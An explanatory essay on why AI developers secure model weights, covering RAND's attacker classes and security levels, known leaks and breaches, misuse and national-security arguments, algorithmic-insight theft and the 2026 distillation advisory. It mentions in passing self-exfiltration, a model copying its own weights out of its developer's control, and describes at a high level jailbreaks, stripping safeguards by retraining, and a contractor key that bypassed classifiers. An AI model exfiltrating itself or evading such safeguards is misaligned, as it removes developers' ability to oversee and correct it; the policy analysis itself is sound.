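# Securing AI Model Weights: Why Rival Camps Support It and Where They Part

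## What model weights are and what it means to secure them

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. A developer such as OpenAI or Google takes months of computing time to produce them and stores them in files on its servers. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Weight security is the effort to keep hackers, employees and foreign spies from stealing a copy. People who agree on little else in AI policy support rules that require developers to protect their weights or to disclose how they do so.

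### What is in the file

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of calculation and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In its simplest form, a layer takes a list of numbers x and computes Wx + b, where W is a large table of numbers and b is a shorter list. Strictly, the entries of W are weights and the entries of b are biases, but most people in the field call both "weights". *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, also uses the word this way and is the source of much of the vocabulary in this area.

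Before training, the numbers are more or less random and the output is gibberish. During training, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each number to make the predictions slightly better. When training stops, the numbers no longer change. Whatever the model has learned about chemistry, Portuguese or computer code is stored somewhere in them.

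The result is a very large but otherwise ordinary file. A trillion numbers at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one commercial hard drive. The same numbers give the same calculations on any suitable machine, so a copy works as well as the original. A developer whose weights have been copied still has them and its service runs as before, so it may not notice the theft.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all of the expense. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It used an estimate that running a model of that generation cost under half a cent per thousand tokens, or less than five dollars for about 750,000 words. According to RAND, a thief still needs the model's architecture, meaning the number of layers and how they connect, and the computing power to run the model. The thief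 might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

A thief would also need software to run the model and people who can set it up. Neither seems like much of an obstacle, since free software for running openly released models does most of the same job. Hardware is a bigger obstacle, because a terabyte-sized model needs a rack of data-centre chips just to hold it in memory, and serving it to millions of users takes far more. Stolen weights would be of little use to someone with only a laptop. A criminal group with rented servers would have a working model, and a state with its own data centres could have something close to the developer's whole service.

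A developer cannot undo the theft of its model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that when a developer releases weights on purpose, hosting sites can delete the files, but anyone who has stored a copy can post it again. The same is true of stolen weights, and the developer also loses its other means of control. While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and fix a fault for all users at once. A thief can retrain the copy so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer's later fixes never reach it. The developer cannot disable the stolen copy, which only becomes outdated over time.

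### Four ways out

Capability can leave a developer by four routes, and locking up the files blocks only the first.

- **Theft of weights** gives the thief a finished model, ready to run.
- **Theft of algorithmic insights**, the techniques and design knowledge used to build a model, gives the thief a better way of building models, which is worth most, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out, to someone who already has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.
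- **Distillation** means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).
- **Deliberate publication** makes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify.

RAND defined the scope slightly differently. It counted distillation as an attack on weights because its subject was "theft, copying, or mimicry", although a company that distils a model does not access the weight file. It excluded published models because guarding one copy of a file is pointless once the file is public.

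RAND gave two reasons for singling out the weights over the three other routes. First, the weights combine the results of all the costly inputs (computing, data and algorithmic improvements), so a thief who takes them needs none of those inputs. Second, the weights are easier to guard. Many people need to know a model's architecture to do their jobs, and an engineer can carry it out of the building in memory, which no one could do with a terabyte of weights. Most staff who work with a model only need to send it inputs and get outputs back, and a developer can let them do that without letting them read the file.

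### RAND's attackers and security levels

Before 2024, when a developer promised "strong security", outsiders had no common way to ask which attackers it could stop. RAND set out to supply one. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies (8 of them in information security) and 6 government specialists in the security of national secrets. They then listed 38 "attack vectors", meaning distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public.

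The 38 fall into nine categories. Four are familiar from computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI software. The other four are access to isolated networks and to signals that equipment gives off, physical entry (including armed break-in), compromised suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of staff. The breadth of the list matters because strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, excellent software defences do not stop a bribed employee or protect a forgotten second copy of the file.

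RAND next sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to stop attackers in that class. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

| Attacker class | Scale of one operation | Level meant to stop it | Typical measures |
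|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor authentication; a log of who opens sensitive files |
| OC2: professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff devices; compulsory outside security reviews |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | SL3 | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; a programme against insider threats |
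| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; encryption of weights even while in use |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

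From OC1 to OC5, the budgets grow tenfold, a hundredfold, tenfold, and then a hundredfold. OC4 operations are routine for the strongest states, which can mount more than 100 of them a year. OC5 covers the few operations that those states care about most.

RAND asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company with roughly SL1 protection. It then placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. Eight of the 38 attack vectors scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals and disgruntled staff may never have considered them.

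SL1 and SL2 require developers to apply good security practice thoroughly. At SL3, the developer has to assume that the attacker is already inside, or knows the system better than the people who built it. RAND therefore recommends reducing the number of people and programs that can access the weights, and protecting the weights with two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. From SL4 onward, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points.

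The limit on outgoing data makes weights harder to steal because the files are so large. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights take up one terabyte and special hardware lets no more than one megabyte per second out of the machines that hold them. Even a thief who controlled everything behind that barrier and used the whole channel would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to get the file out, and the defenders could notice the theft in that time. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it highly effective and compatible with normal use, while others thought it would be useless and would cripple legitimate work.

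RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the corresponding attackers, or most of them, but only that one "could plausibly" make such a claim about a system at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach because some of the necessary equipment did not exist yet and developers would probably need help from the national-security agencies. The analysis assumes a foreign thief working in secret, so the levels understate the difficulty for a company whose own government is prepared to use state power against it at home.

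The lower end of the scale is quite solid, since the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the higher levels: some believed the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, others that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are a compromise between informed opinions, and nobody has tested them against recorded break-ins. RAND itself described the lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The levels also don't specify which models need which protection, or show how secure developers are today, which is a separate and disputed matter. They do provide a shared vocabulary, so that people know what "SL3" means, and it has remained in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopted the same five attacker classes in their 2026 study of algorithmic insights.

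### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they noted other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems.

RAND had earlier counted one definite case of a leading model leaking permanently and one arguable case. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. This is compatible with the count of zero, which covers only thefts. A leak may involve no intruder, because someone who holds the files legitimately can pass them on. The outcome for the developer is much the same whether its model is leaked or stolen.

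No confirmed theft appears to have come to light since, though this is based on press coverage rather than a systematic count. Intruders have, however, reached an AI company's development machines. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. In the first, a criminal group took billing details and credentials. In the second, intruders came in through an outside cloud provider, reached the company's development machines and obtained datasets and "other AI-related data". Entry through a supplier is one of RAND's nine categories. Greig does not mention weights, and at least one customer, the software company Notion, was using Fireworks to run open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

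The lack of publicly known thefts offers little reassurance. RAND noted that the best-resourced intruders mostly stay hidden for years, and many of the national-security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that had copied a model would have good reason to use it quietly. The victim might not know about the theft, and if it did, it would have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

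The silence is weak evidence about theft by states, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has already stolen a leading model, and a one in ten chance that such a theft would have become public by now. Hearing nothing should then lower the 20% only to about 18%. If the thief wanted to sell the model or show it off, the chance of publicity might be nine in ten, and the same silence would lower the 20% to between 2% and 3%. These numbers are invented, but the contrast does not depend on the exact values. The record is fair evidence that criminals have not been dumping stolen frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) on the internet, but it is nearly uninformative about OC4 and OC5, the attackers the upper levels are meant to stop.

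### Three camps

People who want weights secured fall into three camps, according to what they fear most. The misuse camp fears people who would do harm with AI, such as criminals and terrorists. The national-security camp fears that a rival state will gain the advantage. The misalignment camp fears AI systems that act against human intentions, and has a distinct worry about self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of its developer's control. One person may belong to several camps, and the camps' arguments often appear together. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns within a few lines that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale, that a theft could wipe out years of a country's technological advantage, and that it could worsen a race between developers. These fears do not obviously call for the same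 policies on other issues, so why do the three camps agree about weights, and what would end that agreement?

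## Why the misuse camp wants weights secured

A developer that offers its model to the public can limit harm in several ways. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. It runs classifiers, which are separate programs that read users' messages and the model's replies and block forbidden material. Its staff look for abuse and close the accounts responsible. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in its first Risk Report, of February 2026, that it also pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question in a field, and hires firms to search criminal markets for such tricks.

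A thief who copies the weights escapes classifiers, monitoring and bans, because none of these are in the file. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. They have identical weights, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Fable 5 is on general release because it has broader classifiers, while Mythos 5 is open only to invited organisations. Anyone who copied the file would get the model without either set of classifiers.

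A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove it by retraining the model. Retraining may also restore knowledge that the developer tried to leave out. Anthropic removed some material from Claude Opus 4.6's training data to reduce its dangerous abilities, and thinks it plausible that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could undo this.

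The misuse camp concludes that every other safeguard is only as strong as weight security. This is true for people who can steal the weights, and for everyone else once a thief shares them. Otherwise the claim is too strong, because someone who cannot break into a guarded data centre still has to get past the classifiers. Theft is also only one of several routes, and attackers choose the easiest one that gives them what they need. Anthropic's Risk Report listed eight ways someone might get sustained help with a known type of chemical or biological weapon. In two of them, the attacker either steals a private copy of the weights or uses a copy that another thief has stripped of safeguards and spread. Anthropic judged both unlikely and thought a publicly known jailbreak was the most likely route.

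That ranking can change as the other defences improve. When Anthropic wrote the report, it knew of no public universal jailbreak against its newer classifiers since their launch in May 2025. It later judged the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. According to ai.rud.is, the company expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation close the other routes. If so, improving those defences makes weight security more important.

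### What a stolen model is worth to a criminal

Most criminals have easier options than stealing a frontier model. They can rent one, or download an open-weight model that trails the best closed ones by some months (according to ai.rud.is, one of these, GLM 5.3, is as capable as Mythos 5). Theft therefore gives them only some extra ability, free of safeguards, for as long as the stolen model stays ahead of what they could get anyway.

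A thief also has to run the stolen model. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, and a chip with 100 gigabytes of memory rents for $3 an hour. Twenty chips would hold the weights and four more would provide some memory for running the model, so the rent would be $72 an hour, or about $52,000 for a month of continuous use. These figures are assumptions and leave out the cost of the engineers and the theft itself, but a successful gang could still afford the rent. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations it had disrupted, one Russian-speaking criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data of a single victim.

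For ordinary crime, though, a stolen API key is usually more useful than stolen weights. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a paying customer's software to the developer. A thief can sell the key or use it to run attacks at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. The key also gives the thief use of the developer's computers, while someone who steals the weights has to find their own. However, the classifiers usually still apply, and the developer can cancel the key.

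Stealing a model makes more sense when its developer does not sell access to it. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal "Model 2" that it did not plan to release, and OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI has since released Astra. Criminals want such models. The Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, and tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. None of these worked, and the extortionist seems to have wanted access rather than a copy of the weights.

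A terrorist group without engineers is unlikely to steal a model of this size and would struggle to host it. It would more plausibly use a copy that someone else had stolen and made easy to use. This is a reason to stop thefts even by people with no interest in terrorism, such as a gang that steals a model to sell it.

### Biological weapons and hacking

The misuse camp fears that someone planning a biological attack may not need the model for long, because once they have a workable plan, they keep it even if they lose access to the model. A single successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic's Risk Report cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19 and argues that even a modest increase in the risk of a biological attack should be a high priority. A stolen copy of the model would also stay useful, because people's vulnerability to a pathogen does not change from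 month to month as software does.

One of Anthropic's trials gives an idea of how much a model without safeguards can help someone in a short time. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. Another had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, roughly as a thief would have it. The consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet group's plans 25% and the Claude group's 63%, about two and a half times as much and just under the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold. Every participant still made critical errors.

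Opus 4 dates from 2025 and later models are more capable, so the result probably understates what a thief could get now. Anthropic is also not the only company unable to exclude the danger. Bengio and colleagues noted that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

Anthropic doubts that brief access is enough. It expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, because making such a weapon takes months. But it has no confident view, and says someone might draw up a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out alone. Whether brief access is enough matters a great deal for jailbreaks, which a developer can close after a few days, but less for theft, because someone with a stolen copy can keep using it for months.

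Hacking depends much more on continued use. Anthropic found that the attackers in an espionage campaign it disrupted in 2025 used no more techniques than medium-risk groups do, but differed in using an AI agent to orchestrate the attack. The company's 2026 cases fit this pattern. A group in the Chinese province of Hunan had agents searching network equipment for security flaws around the clock, and one workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. A Russian-speaking espionage operator had agents that rebuilt the malware whenever a security product detected it.

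Attackers like these lose a great deal when the developer closes their accounts, and a stolen copy would remove that risk. But they would have to keep paying for computers, and the copy would lose value as defenders used newer models to find and fix the same flaws. A stolen model is therefore a lasting danger in biology and a more temporary one in hacking, though a few months could be long enough to do serious damage.

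### Misuse without theft

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, none of which required stealing weights. Some users had ordinary accounts, and others used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. A single French-speaking activist, using only stolen keys, ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including some that listed people's political opinions. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

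Beyond hacking, The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists six cases that involved software for conventional weapons, including one in which a cell in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Five other cases could have supported biological weapons development, but the users were working scientists, and Anthropic did not assert that they meant harm.

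In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic assessed that the consultant worked with the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on other models installed on local machines, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. No model was stolen in this case, but a stolen model would also keep working after its developer banned the user.

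Better weight security would not have prevented any of these cases. But they cannot show what share of misuse comes from theft, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and could find only misuse on its own service. It would not have seen a criminal running a stolen copy elsewhere.

There is also some evidence that the safeguards work. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or of models in the Mythos class, which have its strongest cyber safeguards. This may be partly because these models were available for only part of the period, and Mythos only to selected users. But if the safeguards also prevented some misuse, a copy of the weights without those safeguards would be more useful to an attacker than anything the people in these cases had.

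### The contractors' API key

People can also gain access to a model without its safeguards even if nobody steals the weights. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms that supply people to write and rate training examples. The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, and had used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no classifiers to block biological material, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The contractors took no weights, and Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it.

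Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure on its human-feedback platforms at the same time. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off both the biological classifiers and the record of suspicious requests for some 50,000 people, who generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic conceded that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got hired. The company later had another model check every message from the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

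Weight security protects against little of the misuse that has come to light so far, and a sceptic could fairly cite these two incidents as examples. A faulty platform and a careless setting gave outsiders much of what a thief would want, without access to the weights. But Anthropic could cut the contractors off in 90 minutes and review eleven months of conversations because they had taken place on its own systems. It could do neither if the weights were stolen. The misuse camp therefore values weight security because it leaves the developer able to discover and correct such mistakes.

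### How much security this fear calls for

SL3 seems like enough security for someone who worries only about criminals and terrorists, since RAND designed it to defend against crime syndicates and insiders. It is also closer to what a company can manage alone. According to *AI Security Priorities*, no single company can handle the threat from states.

Anthropic's recommendations to the industry match the level of security to the type of weapon. For known chemical and biological agents, where the concern is small groups with basic technical training, Anthropic asks developers to take precautions against "opportunistic theft of model weights", such as central control of software updates. For novel agents that could do far more damage than Covid-19, it asks for security roughly in line with SL4, because the likely attackers are expert teams with moderate resources. Google DeepMind also recommends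 a security level for each dangerous capability, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). An earlier version assigned the company's highest level to models that could fully automate its AI research teams, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported, but terrorists would have little use for that ability.

Insiders are a weak point. Anthropic protects its stronger models under its own standard, ASL-3. Unlike RAND's similarly named SL3, ASL-3 does not cover threats from employees who have continuing access to the systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. One such employee, acting for money or out of conviction, could give the weights to criminals. The misuse camp therefore has reason to ask for more than ASL-3 even if it is not concerned about foreign states.

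Attackers are also getting stronger. According to Anthropic's September report, lone operators now sustain campaigns against many victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. RAND's attacker classes depend partly on headcount, so if agents can do the work of ten professionals, one capable criminal begins to resemble a syndicate, and a syndicate may come closer to the routine operations that SL4 is meant to stop. The reported cases give reason to expect the required level to rise, but they are weak evidence of how far, because none involved an attack on a company with SL3 protection.

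A state that stole a model might also pass it to criminals or fail to guard its copy. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a state steals a given model and a 5% chance that the copy then reaches criminals while it is still well ahead of anything they could download, for a combined chance of 1.5%. These numbers are invented, but the second is probably small, since a state that shares a stolen model gives up its advantage and risks exposing the theft. Given such numbers, someone concerned only with misuse would put most of their effort into stopping criminals and insiders directly, and would pay for SL5 only if the possible harm were enormous, as it might be with a novel pathogen. Someone who also counts a state's own hacking and weapons programmes as misuse will want SL4 or SL5 for every frontier model, but that is largely the national-security camp's argument.

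## Why the national-security camp wants weights secured

The national-security camp cares most about which country has the best AI. Its public advocates are mostly American, and the rival they have in mind is usually China. They think the best American models are months or years ahead of anyone else's, and that this lead will bring military and economic power. A rival that copied the weights could eliminate the lead in a day.

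Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for securing model weights in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that American companies would spend trillions of dollars on AI and that a rival could match all of it by stealing one file. He asked readers to imagine the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

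Aschenbrenner thought stealing GPT-4 would do little for China. He worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and above all about a model that can do AI research. A country that was far behind could steal such a model, run many copies and have them design better models, which would design better ones still. It and the country it stole from would then be in a desperate race, with strong reasons to skip safety work. He wanted companies to start preparing years ahead, because security that can stop a state from stealing weights needs new hardware and differently designed data centres.

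He also appealed to the fears of the other two camps. Terrorists or a rogue state could steal a model and get around its safeguards, and an isolated data centre is the first line of defence against a misaligned model. He treated the lead itself as a safety measure, because a country that is one or two years ahead can afford an extra six months of safety research, while a country that is one or two months ahead cannot. (Others think that protecting a lead makes the race worse.)

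Aschenbrenner argues that security should be compulsory because no company wants to bear the burden alone. If security slows one company by 10%, that company loses ground to its American competitors, but if it slows all of them equally, the country keeps most of its speed and has something left to protect.

Whether better security is worth a slowdown depends on the size of the lead. A 10% slowdown means losing about 1.2 months of progress a year. If theft would wipe out a twelve-month lead, that slowdown is worthwhile if the added security cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 10 percentage points (1.2 divided by 12). With a shorter lead, the cut would have to be larger. Aschenbrenner skipped this calculation by assuming that without better security, rivals would steal everything at once.

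### The case from officials and former officials

President Trump has called American leadership in AI a "national security imperative". An opinion piece reposted by The Greek Courier (2025) repeated the phrase and argued that the government should prepare every frontier developer to defend its weights against the most capable states.

Tarun Chhabra worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and now heads national security at Anthropic. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the country leading in AI would shape this century's global order. He said access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. He also said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies made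 perhaps a hundred times as many of them.

Chhabra's recommendations cover chips, chipmaking equipment, remote access to computing and models, and shared standards for trustworthy AI. He does not recommend that developers guard their weights better, but his argument supports doing so. Export controls on chips work mainly by making it hard for China to train a frontier model, and a stolen model is already trained. The controls also make theft more attractive, since a state that cannot build such a model has more to gain by stealing one.

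Chhabra's employer competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial as well as a security interest in these policies. That does not make the argument wrong, and people without a commercial stake make similar ones. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US commission on relations with China, said China may want to steal weights, algorithms or chips to help its own industry and to undermine American markets and influence.

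### What a state could do with a stolen model

A stolen model does not come with the computers to run it. Suppose the developer's country has 100 units of AI computing power and the thief's country has a fifth of that, or 20 units. The developer's country runs its best model on 50 units and uses the other 50 to train a successor, which takes six months. The successor therefore costs 300 unit-months of computing. (All these figures are invented.)

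If the developer's country can run a million copies of a model on 50 units of computing power, a country with 20 units that stole the model could run 400,000 copies by using all its computers. Each copy would be as capable as the original. That would be plenty for breaking into foreign networks or helping to design weapons, though probably not for supplying a whole economy.

If the thief instead used all 20 units to train its own successor, training would take 15 months and leave no computers to run the stolen model. By then, the developer's country would have had its own successor for nine months. This assumes that the thief's training methods are as good as the developer's. If they needed three times as much computing for the same result, training would take 45 months.

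Stealing a model's weights would erase the lead at first, but the lead would reopen because the thief has fewer chips and perhaps worse methods. The thief could prevent this by stealing the next model too. A state that copied each new model soon after its completion would never need to train its own, and would lag only by the time each theft took.

A stolen model that could do AI research would also help the thief. If it made training three times as efficient, the 45 months would fall to 15. But the developer's country would have the same model and more computers to run it on, so it wouldn't obviously lose its lead for good. Aschenbrenner replied that China might build data centres faster and be less cautious. Chhabra's figures give some support to the point about data centres, since China added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than ten times what the United States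 added. But China is short of chips rather than electricity, so chip controls would still matter after a theft.

The state that steals the model may have less than a fifth of the computing power. Chhabra's two ratios suggest that the United States and its partners make about 400 times as much AI computing power a year as China does, although Chinese developers also use imported chips and rent computers abroad. With a fiftieth of the computing power, the state would need more than twelve years to train the successor, even with equally good methods. It could also run fewer copies of the stolen model, but theft would be its only way to get a model that good.

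### Algorithmic insights

The gap between 15 and 45 months in the example comes entirely from knowing how to train models well. Aschenbrenner thought protecting this knowledge was even more urgent than protecting weights, because companies were already making the discoveries that future models would depend on. He guessed that chip controls raised China's computing costs about threefold, and that American secrets could be worth as much as having ten to a hundred times more computing power.

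RAND's follow-up report on algorithmic insights provides a check on those numbers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research which found that, from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. If Aschenbrenner's guess about the chip controls is right, stealing one year's worth of American techniques would roughly cancel them out. The secrets would be worth ten times more computing power only if China's methods were more than two years behind, and a hundred times more only if they were more than four years behind.

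Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that American companies would leak the key AI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese models now trail the best American ones by only months. That is consistent with his prediction, but Chinese researchers may also have made the same discoveries themselves or learned from published work.

Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. A limit on outgoing data won't stop an insight that fits in a sentence. A company can keep weights on servers, which rules out many attacks on laptops, but it can't confine an idea that a team needs to discuss. Some of the most valuable insights are also among the simplest. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the core idea behind the transformer, the design that most language models use, could have leaked through an overheard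 phone call.

The study drew on 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights. Six were additions to RAND's framework, including questioning staff in casual conversation, watching a screen over someone's shoulder and learning from former employees. The experts worried most about people, whether spies or careless employees. They also thought even amateurs could exploit former employees and exposed passwords.

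The US Justice Department's 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer shows how simple this can be. According to the indictment, the engineer pasted material from Google's source files into a notes app on a work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not notice at the time, although Aschenbrenner thought the company probably had the best security of any leading AI developer.

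Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker that RAND uses in its levels for weights. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Systems that detect intruders; private copies of AI tools for internal tests | Small |
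| ISL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Informal need-to-know sharing; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, with lists of who may see what; no personal devices for AI research | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading states | Two people present for access to the most sensitive insights; shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel | Large |
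| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No one works in more than one top compartment; no remote work on insights; living quarters on site | Security takes priority even when systems are down |

Compartments, which limit each person to part of the company's knowledge, are the main defence. They also hinder research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts disagreed on whether the highest levels of security were worth the disruption. Most of those from intelligence thought shielded rooms and similar measures were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted it.

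Aschenbrenner was more hopeful. He thought only dozens of people at a company needed to know the important details of a given breakthrough, and pointed out that trading firms keep their strategies secret even though an employee could reveal them in an hour's conversation. But trading firms don't have to defend their best ideas against a foreign intelligence service, so their success is better evidence that AI companies can prevent ordinary leaks than that they can stop spies.

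Protecting insights also requires protecting weights, since the weights reveal some of the methods that produced them. Someone worried about criminals may be content to secure only the weights, because a training method is of little use to a gang without a data centre. (Some techniques for improving a finished model are an exception, because they need so little compute that even a small team could apply them to an open-weight model.) Insights matter much more to the national-security camp, because a state has the engineers and at least some of the computers to use what it steals.

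### The September 2026 advisory

Aschenbrenner named two assets to protect, weights and algorithmic secrets. He did not discuss distillation (training on a stronger model's answers), but by 2026 it had become the American government's main public complaint. In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that each account on its own might look like an ordinary customer's.

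On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling U.S. AI models. The agencies wrote that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

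SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the methods. The companies allegedly spread requests across many accounts and bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that hide where a request comes from. DeepSeek prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step, because a student model trained on those steps learns how to solve a problem as well as the answer. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release by Anthropic.

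The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

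The agencies accept that distillation is a common and useful technique. They object to the scale of the distillation and the evasion of the American companies' rules. Those companies also face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers who say the companies trained on copyrighted work without permission. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, adds that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. This shows that the borrowing goes both ways, although using a published model is different from opening fraudulent accounts.

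It is less clear how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

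The details in the advisory are not enough to decide between them. The agencies said DeepSeek's campaign contributed to its V3 and R1 models, but several of the American models on their list, such as GPT-5, came out months after DeepSeek first released those two. These American models could have helped with later versions but not with the results that made DeepSeek famous. The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, DeepSeek had said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

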